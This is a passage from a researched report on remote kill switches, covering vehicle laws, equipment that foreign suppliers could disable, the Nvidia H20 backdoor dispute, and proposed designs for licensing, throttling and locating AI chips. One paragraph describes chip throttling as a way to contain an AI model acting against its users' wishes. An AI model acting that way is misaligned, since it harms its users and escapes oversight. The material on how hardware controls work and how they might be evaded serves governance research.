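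Florida's bill changed even more. The Florida Senate's *SB 1444* (2025) would have let only police remotely disable a car, and only to prevent a felony. The final law, Florida Statutes' *Vehicle kill switches; prohibited uses* (2025), also exempts the car's owner, companies that offer leases or payment programmes, and all vehicle manufacturers. It therefore restrains hackers and other strangers more than the companies most likely to have a kill switch. NIADA again took some of the credit for the changes in *Team effort leads to amending Florida law to protect dealers* (2025).

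A 2026 Colorado bill would have stopped lenders from disabling cars to enforce payment, as described in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Bill Would Reshape Auto Repossessions and Create 3-Day Return Right* (2026). It died in committee after its sponsor met PassTime and a dealers' group, according to PassTime's *Update on Colorado HB 26-1261* (2026). The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2547* proposed a stricter ban on making or selling cars that anyone could disable remotely. Montana's and Florida's laws restrict only the use of remote disabling, so companies can keep building it into their products.

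American law on these products has generally restrained the power to disable them, and none of these measures orders a company to use that power. But the restraints are patchy and have mostly not applied to lenders, who are responsible for the best-documented abuse. Some exceptions are easier to defend, such as Montana's, which lets a company disable stolen property with the owner's consent. People usually justify the wartime shut-off of farm machinery stolen in Ukraine on the same grounds.

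Montana's safety exceptions may be too narrow. Montana Code Annotated's *Kill switches on personally owned property* (2025) lists several, including one for imminent critical faults, but all concern motor vehicles. If Samsung had to disable phones with an update today, as it did with the Note 7, it would probably need a court order for those in Montana or risk paying $10,000 per phone.

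## Equipment that a foreign supplier could switch off

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine, and sent some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. An unnamed local businessman told CNN that the combine harvesters would not start when they arrived because someone had locked them remotely. He is the main source for the story, and it is unclear whether Deere or the dealer sent the command. His account is still plausible because modern Deere machines have mobile modems and GPS.

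The writer Cory Doctorow pointed out that anyone who could lock stolen harvesters could also lock the ones farmers had paid for. A country that imports such machines also has to worry that the supplier's government may be able to order the company to lock them. The sovereignty objection is that a country loses some control over its own affairs when it relies on equipment that another state could turn off.

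### Jets, buses and solar inverters

Many European air forces fly the F-35, an American fighter jet. In March 2025 the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing for Ukraine, and European politicians began asking whether Washington could ground their jets. The Pentagon's F-35 office said the jet had no kill switch, and nobody has produced evidence of one.

Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, agrees that there is no switch but quotes the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on the jet's dependence on the United States. The jet needs constant maintenance, software updates, and intelligence for mapping and targeting. A former US defence official told Farrell and Newman that all of this "flows back through the United States", which could block it. Without this support, a fleet could presumably keep flying for a while but would become less and less useful.

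Portugal's defence minister questioned whether his country should buy the F-35, and Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88. Denmark arguably had more reason for alarm than either, since President Trump was talking about taking Greenland from it. Denmark nevertheless decided in October 2025 to buy 16 more.

There is better evidence of remote access to Chinese-made buses. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a Chinese Yutong bus and a Dutch VDL bus in a disused mine, where outside signals could not interfere. Ruter found that Yutong could connect to its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the mobile network. Ruter did not find that Yutong had misused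 its access.

Ruter kept its buses but said it would set stricter security requirements for future purchases and look for ways to delay incoming signals, so that it could examine updates before the buses received them.

The evidence about solar inverters is more mixed. An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses, and many inverters connect to the internet for maintenance. Grid companies can put a firewall between the inverter and its maker. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart some Chinese-made inverters and found communication devices, including mobile radios, that the product documents did not list. A hidden radio could bypass the firewall. But the sources were anonymous, and they did not name the manufacturers or say how many inverters were affected. An undocumented part may also have an innocent explanation, such as a manufacturer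 using the same circuit board in several products.

Reuters also reported that in November 2024 someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. The incident suggests that ordinary maintenance connections are enough to shut inverters off, without a hidden radio. Also in November 2024, Lithuania passed a law to block Chinese remote access to larger solar, wind and battery sites. Operators could keep their Chinese hardware if they cut off the remote access.

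### A proposal to put switches in exported weapons

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain has argued that exported weapons should have the kind of switch that F-35 buyers feared. His article *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* appeared in Scientific American in 2014, after the insurgent group ISIS had captured Mosul and three Iraqi divisions' worth of American equipment.

One of his designs was a weapon that would stop working on a set date unless it received a coded renewal from a satellite. The renewals would arrive automatically unless there was a reason to withhold them, such as the weapon having been stolen. An operating licence for an AI chip would work the same way.

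Zittrain saw that it mattered who held the switch. If Iraq's government had held it, Iraq could have disabled its own captured tanks. A switch held by the supplier would turn weapons into "a service rather than a product". He expected many buyers to go elsewhere in that case, although some might find that only the United States would sell to them. He also imagined giving the switch to the United Nations Security Council, where China or Russia could usually veto its use.

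He conceded that a switch might fail or an enemy might hack it. Governments might also export more weapons because they trusted the switches, which would leave everyone worse off if the switches proved easy to bypass.

Schneier linked to the essay in *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), and most commenters were hostile. One argued that anyone with enough time alone with a weapon could remove the switch, so it would work only once, as a surprise. Another noted that missiles may sit in bunkers without power for 20 years, so they would have no running clock to trigger an expiry date. The same commenter pointed out that cheap GPS jammers would defeat any weapon meant to work only in one region. An enemy could use a jammer to disable a missile that needed a signal, and a thief could use one to get around the regional limit on a missile that worked without a signal.

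Many of these commenters were anonymous, but their engineering points are sound. The points apply less to AI chips, which run on mains power and depend heavily on software. One reader, who thought a switch could work only in software-heavy weapons like the F-35, also asked which country would buy weapons that the US could disarm at will.

### China's complaint about the H20

China's government raised a similar question in July 2025 about the H20, a relatively weak AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. The Trump administration had blocked its sale to China in April and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden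 way into a system that bypasses its normal security.

According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The state news agency Xinhua (2025) reported the same grounds. The regulator didn't name the experts, publish test results or identify a flaw.

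Neither point shows that the H20 contained a switch. The lawmakers' bill had not advanced since its introduction in May and would not have affected chips already made. The experts' claim, if true, would show only that Nvidia knew how to build such functions.

Chinese officials still had some reason to be suspicious. That same month, the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended "leveraging new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of certain countries. Chinese officials could fairly have read "existing" to mean that American chips already had such features. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might control chips and devices remotely through deliberate backdoors, and suggested using domestic chips in sensitive posts.

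Nvidia told reporters that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access made users trust it less. Nvidia also rejected comparisons with phone locks, because owners control those and can choose not to use them. It likened a switch in a GPU to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

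Nvidia's denial was categorical, but the company offered no outside audit, so Chinese buyers had to take its word. The denial does not rule out tracking, and Kellerman says Nvidia has confirmed that its AI chips can collect and transmit location data. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America. The customer operates the tool, so it fits Nvidia's distinction between software the user controls and a switch somebody else controls.

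### What happened to Nvidia's sales in China

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs thought the largest likely fine for the company was 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal security review was a much greater threat. In 2023 the same regulator ruled that Micron, an American memory-chip maker, had failed one. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them.

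In August 2025 Chinese authorities told a range of companies not to use the H20, particularly for government or national-security work, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Asianet Newsable. Nvidia had expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China after the American block ended. It reported no H20 revenue from China for the quarter that ended on 27 July, according to Fortune, but that was four days before the summons, and Washington had only just begun issuing licences. In the following quarter, which is a better guide, the H20 brought in about $50 million. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large orders had never materialised because of geopolitical tensions and growing competition, according to TrendForce.

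China may have had reasons other than fear of a switch to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips. After the US lifted its block, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese leaders found this insulting and pushed harder for companies to avoid the chip. Notebookcheck reports that the advice to stop buying Nvidia chips altogether came from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, which had long promoted domestic chips.

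Later restrictions fit this industrial policy better than they fit a worry about one chip:

- In September 2025 regulators barred China's biggest technology companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market (Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025)). Officials reportedly said that Chinese processors could now match such products.
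- By November the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Sites less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). This also affected AMD and Intel, which the regulator had not mentioned in July.
- After Washington agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200, Beijing reportedly asked companies to pause their orders (Carroll 2026, *Nvidia’s chips are back in China?*).

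Beijing then relented for a time, approving orders by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for about 400,000 H200s, according to HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*. A government convinced that Washington could switch the chips off would be unlikely to approve those orders. But Beijing may have considered the risk acceptable for private companies and not for the state's own systems, which would be consistent with the August 2025 notices.

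Despite the approvals, Nvidia still had no H200 revenue from China in May 2026, which Trump blamed on China's policy of self-sufficiency (Caixin Global, 2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had already said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to essentially zero (Tom's Hardware). In its forecast for August to October 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from selling data-centre processors to China.

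China's wish to build up Huawei and its other chipmakers therefore seems to explain more of the lost sales than fear of a switch does. It accounts for restrictions on chips that had not been publicly alleged to contain a switch, and it was still reducing sales long after the H20 dispute. But the two motives are hard to separate fully. Fear of foreign switches gives a government good reason to want its own chips, and a government may also claim that fear to justify protecting its chipmakers. The American proposals made such a claim easier to make, even though Congress had not passed any of them.

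### The American defence bill

American lawmakers have similar worries about Chinese products. The annual defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December 2026, would require companies to track their chips and would ban Chinese vehicles from the United States until at least 2042 (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House had not yet voted on it.

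The stated reason for tracking chips is to combat smuggling. The vehicle ban would write into law a policy that began with a regulation in early 2025. The Biden administration justified that regulation by the risk of sensitive driver data reaching China. When the Commerce Department proposed the regulation, it also warned that a foreign adversary might manipulate cars remotely.

General Motors and Toyota lobbied for the bill, so commercial interests were involved here too. Some lawmakers want to go further, with ownership limits that could affect carmakers based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). A carmaker that failed an ownership test could not keep selling its cars, even if it proved that they had no remote access.

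China's embassy objected in July to putting the chip measures in the defence bill, and a spokesman told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The objection was somewhat hypocritical, given what Beijing had done to Nvidia's sales. But a buyer in a neutral country could reasonably ask why it should accept American chips that report their location when the United States won't accept Chinese cars, partly because of the data they collect. One answer is that a chip's approximate location reveals much less than a car's cameras and microphones do, but that answer would not cover a chip that someone in the United States could also turn off.

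For now, such buyers matter more to American exporters than China does. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The lawful foreign owners of those chips would then be in other countries, many of them American allies.

### How much the fear changes purchases

China and the United States excluded foreign products when domestic manufacturers were ready to replace them. Denmark had no European alternative comparable to the F-35 and bought more F-35s. Ruter and Lithuania mostly tried to limit the supplier's access to equipment already in use. These are a few well-publicised cases, and some buyers may have quietly chosen another supplier. Still, they suggest that buyers who fear a remote shutdown usually change the terms of a purchase, and abandon it only when they have an alternative they like.

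Most countries have no such alternative for advanced AI chips. Kellerman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip design market at 70% to 95%. The European Union's Chips Act aims to raise Europe's share of global chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030, but estimates suggest it will reach only 11.7%. Many European buyers would probably keep buying American chips with a remote-disable function, even if they strongly disliked the function.

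Over a longer period, the function could cost American companies much more. Kellerman's main argument is that remote control of chips would give the United States enormous power, but only for as long as American companies dominated chip design. Every use of the switch, or even a credible threat to use it, would give other governments a reason to fund a rival. Huawei could advertise that its chips have no American switch, although its customers would then have to wonder whether they have a Chinese one.

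Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for August to October 2026, about twice that of a year earlier. It can afford to lose one very large market while demand elsewhere is this high, but it might not be able to afford losing Europe and the Gulf as well.

### What could reassure buyers

Buyers can guard against this by inspecting equipment, and Ruter showed that a transport company can do some of that itself. But proving that a switch doesn't exist is much harder than proving that one does, especially in a chip with billions of transistors. From 2010, a centre that Huawei paid for and British intelligence oversaw inspected the company's telecoms equipment for use in Britain. The inspectors found serious engineering flaws, which they did not blame on the Chinese state, and eventually said that they could give only limited assurance. Despite a decade of inspection, the government ordered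 Huawei's removal from 5G networks in 2020, after American sanctions forced the company to change its chip suppliers.

Buyers might also accept a switch that they partly control, such as one that works only if the supplier's government and the buyer's both approve. This would protect an honest country from a sudden shut-off in a trade dispute. But it would also let a government that was helping smugglers block a shut-off, much as China or Russia would usually have vetoed the use of Zittrain's Security Council switch against a friend.

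A supplier could instead publish a short list of reasons for a shut-off. Confirmed theft might be as acceptable a reason to disable chips as it was to disable the Melitopol harvesters. "National security" could cover almost anything. But a published list is only a promise, and Kellerman notes that in wartime the US government could plausibly order companies to disable chips regardless of what they had told their customers.

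The promise would be more convincing if the buyer could check the list in the chip's firmware and hold back any update that changed it, as Ruter hopes to do with its buses. But a smuggler with the same right could hold back an update meant to stop smuggling.

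## How an AI chip could be made to stop working

The obvious way to stop a chip remotely is to send it a command, as the owner of a lost phone does, but a smuggler could prevent the command from arriving by keeping the chip offline. A phone thief has to go online eventually, whereas an AI chip can do useful work for years in a data centre with no outside connection.

Most designs therefore rely on operating licences that expire unless renewed. If the smuggler cuts the connection, no renewal arrives and the chip stops by itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this "the only reliable way" to build a remote off-switch, because a chip's owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip.

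If the system breaks down, a chip whose permission expires will stop, even if its owner has done nothing wrong, whereas a chip that stops only on command will keep running. Expiry therefore requires the authority to keep renewing permission for every lawful owner for as long as the chips are in use.

### Operating licences in firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that runs on a device's own components. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes how a firmware update could add an operating licence to existing chips. One version works like this:

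1. The chip generates a random number that it will use only once, and its owner sends the number to the authority.
2. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number. The licence allows a certain amount of work.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key stored in its firmware. The public key can confirm a signature but can't create one, so the owner can't write new licences.
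4. The chip adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts until it receives another licence.

The meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations, because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. An Nvidia A100 running at 1.41 billion cycles a second would use that up in just over eight days. A chip could also measure electricity or the amount of data it moves to memory, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Using several meters would make a false reading easier to spot.

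In an even simpler version, each licence names one chip and has a serial number, and the chip rejects any licence it has already used. But an owner could stockpile these licences in case the authority stopped issuing them. The owner couldn't do this if each licence had to match the latest random number generated by the chip.

The chip never has to go online in this system, which researchers call "offline licensing". An owner could collect the requests from an isolated data centre and submit them through a website or by email.

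Chip companies already do something similar for commercial reasons. Intel On Demand sells licences that unlock functions already built into a processor. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. Petrie thinks an operating licence would probably be simpler than that restriction, because the chip wouldn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. These examples show that the basic idea works with ordinary customers, but they are weaker evidence that it would work with buyers who would spend millions of dollars to get round a restriction.

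Petrie estimated in 2024 that firmware licences could, at best, reach both new and already-sold chips within a year. Nvidia's documentation suggested that its H100 had the necessary security features. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also proposed firmware licences as an early precaution for chips going to places with a high risk of smuggling. More than two years later, there is no sign that any AI chip on sale needs a firmware licence.

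Nvidia designed the H100's security for cloud computing, where several customers may share a machine, not to protect the chip from an owner who can take it apart. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that firmware would be quicker to introduce than new hardware but more vulnerable to well-funded tampering.

That paper also describes licensing as a "controllable pause button", because an authority could use it to stop far more than smuggled chips. A regulator might refuse to renew licences for chips that an inspector couldn't find, or delay everyone's licences if someone discovered a dangerous AI capability. The chip would work the same way in both cases, so a buyer who accepted the first use would have to trust the authority with the second.

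Petrie would not let chipmakers decide who gets a licence, because they might fear bad publicity from refusing a customer. He suggests a chip could require signatures from several regulators, so a thief who stole one regulator's key still couldn't issue licences.

### Thousands of small switches

A firmware licence relies on a few central checks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks into the chip's circuits. Each check, called a "security block", generates its own one-time number, needs its own licence, and controls a small but essential piece of logic, such as adding numbers or routing data.

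Every block stores an allowance that follows four rules:

- It starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
- It rises by a set amount when the block receives a valid licence.
- It falls by one with each operation the block permits.
- When it reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

A fault in one part of a chip can spoil the whole calculation, so anyone trying to use an unlicensed chip would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie's design is meant to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to protect every weak point and an attacker needs to find only one.

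The blocks would take up little space. Each needs at most 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would need up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. Even blocks three times as large would use only 1.5% of the H100's transistors, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Fitting thousands of blocks into the layout could be harder. Petrie also acknowledges that a flaw in the blocks could stop lawful customers from using their chips.

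Renewals would also become more cumbersome. Petrie estimates that each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of one-time numbers, which might worry the operators of isolated data centres, who try to let out as little data as possible. His estimate fits a chip with roughly 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks and 128-bit numbers, each chip would have to send 160 kilobytes, and a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to send 16 gigabytes, which could no longer be done by email.

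The authority would have to choose how long licences last. Short licences would stop a smuggled chip sooner, but long ones would give an honest operator more time to fix a broken connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days. Those would help an operator only while the chips stayed switched on, because the allowance returns to zero at every restart. After a power cut, every chip in a data centre would need a new licence before it could resume work.

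Petrie would also use several kinds of cryptography in the same chip, and include some blocks that use none, so that breaking one algorithm wouldn't disable all the checks. The paper presents a design and analyzes possible attacks, but Petrie did not build a chip to test the design.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

A usage meter can record how much work a chip has done but not what the work was for. Petrie and colleagues propose adding a "guarantee processor" that could check some of this, in a system they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, examine the data and instructions passing through, and block operations that broke its rules. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both processors.

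The mechanism could, for example, halt a training run that exceeded a compute limit, or require safety tests at regular intervals. It could also require an operating licence for all use of the chip, or stop the chip if the owner didn't install a firmware update every three months or so. Users' intentions would still be hard to judge, because a model searching a program for security flaws may do the same calculations whether its user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them.

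The enclosure would have a separate shut-off. If the enclosure's sensors detected tampering, the shut-off would erase the device's secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses to destroy the AI chip. The designers would keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. That would make it an interlock, but the owner could still lose an expensive chip to a false alarm.

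A developer could use FlexHEG only to prove a claim, such as that a model had been trained with less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing how the model worked. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say that a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows that someone has interfered with it but does not disable the chip, would be enough for this purpose. Rules about future use need an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it, because the chip must stop before anyone can get round the rules.

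The power to change the rules could belong to the owner, to one government or to a group of governments. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights. Under it, a chip without a licence could still run small workloads or models that the authorities had approved as safe. A foreign hospital might then be able to keep using a diagnostic model during a trade dispute. But the authorities couldn't reliably make owners update the baseline, so a loophole in it might stay open for the life of the chip.

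Petrie and Aarne consider four ways to add these functions: building them into new chips, attaching extra hardware to existing ones, changing firmware, or running software on the ordinary processors that manage AI chips. Building them into new chips would be the most secure option but would take the longest. Modifying the part that connects a chip to the network might be quicker, and another company might be able to do it without the chipmaker's help.

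Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG to add only 1% or 2% to costs in typical cases, or perhaps 5% if regulation required it, and to work without frequent false positives. No finished device exists to measure against these targets. They are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

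A chip could slow down when its licence ran out. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, a research organisation, under which an unlicensed GPU would run at 1% of its normal performance.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes ways to slow a chip through its memory system. AI chips constantly fetch data and keep some of it in a cache, a small, fast memory close to the circuits that do the calculations. The proposed controls could shrink the usable cache, delay requests to it, limit how often it responds, or restrict access to another fast memory inside each processing core.

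A language model first processes the user's prompt and then generates an answer, and the controls affect these stages differently. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the main calculation in the first stage by 80% but in the second by only 3%. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the second stage by 80% and the first by 3%. An authority would need to use at least two controls to slow both stages this much.

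Each control would need at most about 10,000 extra flip-flops (circuits that store one bit), which is tiny for a GPU. The slowest control took about 80,000 clock cycles to take full effect. That is around 57 microseconds at the A100's speed, although the paper gives the time as about 50 milliseconds. All these results come from a simulated A100, so they still need testing on a real chip.

A chip slowed by 80% runs at a fifth of its normal speed, so a smuggler would need five of them to do the work of one normal chip. This slowdown would make smuggling much less attractive without making the chips useless. At 1% of normal speed, the smuggler would need 100 chips.

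Ma and Forzani worry mainly about an AI model that acts against its users' wishes. Slowing the chip might give people time to investigate such a model without shutting down everything else on the machine. They leave open how to detect the model and who would trigger the slowdown. A smuggler might block a trigger signal sent from outside, so throttling would work better against smuggling if it began automatically when a licence expired.

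### Checking where a chip is

Location verification disables nothing. It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and stops timing.
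4. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the speed of light, gives the greatest possible distance between them.

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it isn't in mainland China. It is probably much closer, because signals travel about a third slower in optical fibre, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign the challenge.

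A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be far away or it might be nearby on a congested network. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat any chip that might be in a restricted country as if it were in one. This would make evasion harder, but it could cast suspicion on an honest owner with a poor connection.

Using several landmarks gives a better estimate, because each reply places the chip inside a circle around that server and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of this method on a cloud machine. The method accepted the true data-centre location but ruled out only 9 of 11 false ones. One of the 169 servers that responded gave a physically impossible result, apparently because its registered location was wrong. The method discards such errors by comparing the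 servers' results.

The cost would be small. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At its latest quarterly sales rate, Nvidia takes in $12.5 million in revenue about every 15 minutes.

Nvidia has already built location verification for Fleet Intelligence, its optional monitoring tool. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence is now generally available and can also check cryptographically that a customer's GPUs are genuine. An optional tool won't catch smugglers who don't install it, but this one makes it harder to argue that the basic technique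 is impractical.

A signed reply is also harder to fake than a label. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Inspectors allegedly saw dummy servers in place of the real ones, with matching serial-number stickers, but the dummies couldn't have signed a challenge.

But the method works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network. It can't track chips being moved through a warehouse in a crate, or smuggled chips that never go online. Avellar and Grunewald recommend investigating suspicious results with video or on-site inspections.

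Adding a rule to a chip's firmware could turn location verification into a shut-off. Petrie and colleagues describe a "location restriction", which puts a chip into a limited mode unless it can confirm that it is in a permitted area. Whoever ran the landmarks could then disable a particular chip by refusing to answer it. To guard against this, the designers suggest hiding each chip's identity from the landmarks, or letting chips rely on landmarks run by several countries. Since a firmware change could add such a restriction, a buyer who is told that a chip only reports its location has good reason to ask who can change its firmware.

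### How close these designs are to working

In an April 2026 study, Ansari rates 20 ways to govern AI hardware on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working prototypes or finished systems exist. "Near-term" means engineers still have work to do but don't need new fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear plan for building it. Where the literature disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

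The study lists seven ways to enforce rules:

| Enforcement method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies refusing service | Currently deployable |
| Limits on connections between chips | Near-term for limits outside the chip; speculative for limits built into it |
| Off-switches built into hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Export controls | Currently deployable |
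| Licensing of large training runs | Currently deployable for reporting to regulators; requires R&D for enforcement by hardware |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Currently deployable for monitoring and equipment bans; near-term for comprehensive controls |

The methods already available to governments and companies act on people, sales and services. The methods that would make a chip stop itself all still require R&D, as do flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). Software for location verification is near-term. A system that would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it could start is speculative.

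The political rating for remote disabling reflects a judgement that many countries would refuse to give another state this power, and better engineering might not persuade them.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, which a licence depends on, and that the chips would then take about 4 years to become widespread. The total is about five and a half to eight years, so if companies had started in April 2026, the technology would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

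Petrie and Aarne reach a similar total for hardware built into new chips. They allow 1 to 4 years to add it to the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Onni Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report that gave the estimate of 18 months to 4 years, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate authors. All of these figures are informed guesses about products that no company has committed to making.

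Location verification has moved faster than some researchers expected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated it highly feasible but estimated it would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald now estimate about one year, and Nvidia's optional software accounts for much of the work. A compulsory version would still have to withstand owners who tried to falsify their chips' location.

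If a legislature required an off-switch now, it would have no finished product to test, as Congress had none when it ordered drunk-driving detectors in 2021. The technical problem is different, though. Car companies need a sensor that can measure alcohol through the air or skin, which is difficult, whereas a chip can check a digital signature with well-established cryptography. The hard part for chips is designing a check that still works after someone who wants to remove it has had the chip for years.

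How much protection a chip needs depends on who is trying to tamper with it. Ansari argues that tampering should cost companies and smugglers more than obeying the rules. A government with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so thousands of times would be much harder. For governments, Ansari would accept protection that leaves visible evidence of tampering, as international nuclear inspectors do. This standard is easier to meet than making a chip nobody can break into, but it works only if inspectors can visit the data centre.

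Delay could also make the technology less effective. Ansari warns that China's investment in its own chipmakers could weaken American leverage in about the time it would take to develop and widely deploy the strongest designs. An off-switch that became common in 2034 would not affect Chinese chips made without one.

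## US bills on tracking and disabling AI chips

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a companion bill, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), with four Democrats and three other Republicans. Both bills required AI chips to have location verification before export. They also gave the Commerce Department a way to order functions that would change how a smuggled chip worked, but the sponsors soon dropped that provision.

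### The May 2025 bill

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would first give Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before anyone exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Commerce could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Anyone with an export licence would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

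The second part of the bill touched on disabling chips. Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department were to study what else chips should contain, including "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computing a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The bill did not specify the modification, which could have meant slowing a chip to 1% of its normal speed or stopping it altogether.

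Commerce would have had to require any mechanism it judged appropriate on exported chips within two years of finishing the study, without another vote in Congress. The study's aims included "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Secretary of Commerce considered appropriate. A Secretary who wanted an operating licence in every exported chip could therefore probably have ordered one within about three years, even for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

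The bill also stated that better security might allow looser export controls and larger shipments to friendly countries, which would benefit exporters and foreign buyers. It directed the Commerce Department to recommend such changes in annual reports. A company that disliked tracking might still accept it in order to sell more chips.

### How the sponsors dropped disabling

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (15 July 2025), a proposed replacement for the whole bill, states that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality". Its examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which restricts a device outside a permitted area. The act therefore would not direct Commerce to require chips that stop on command or that lock themselves after leaving Malaysia, for example.

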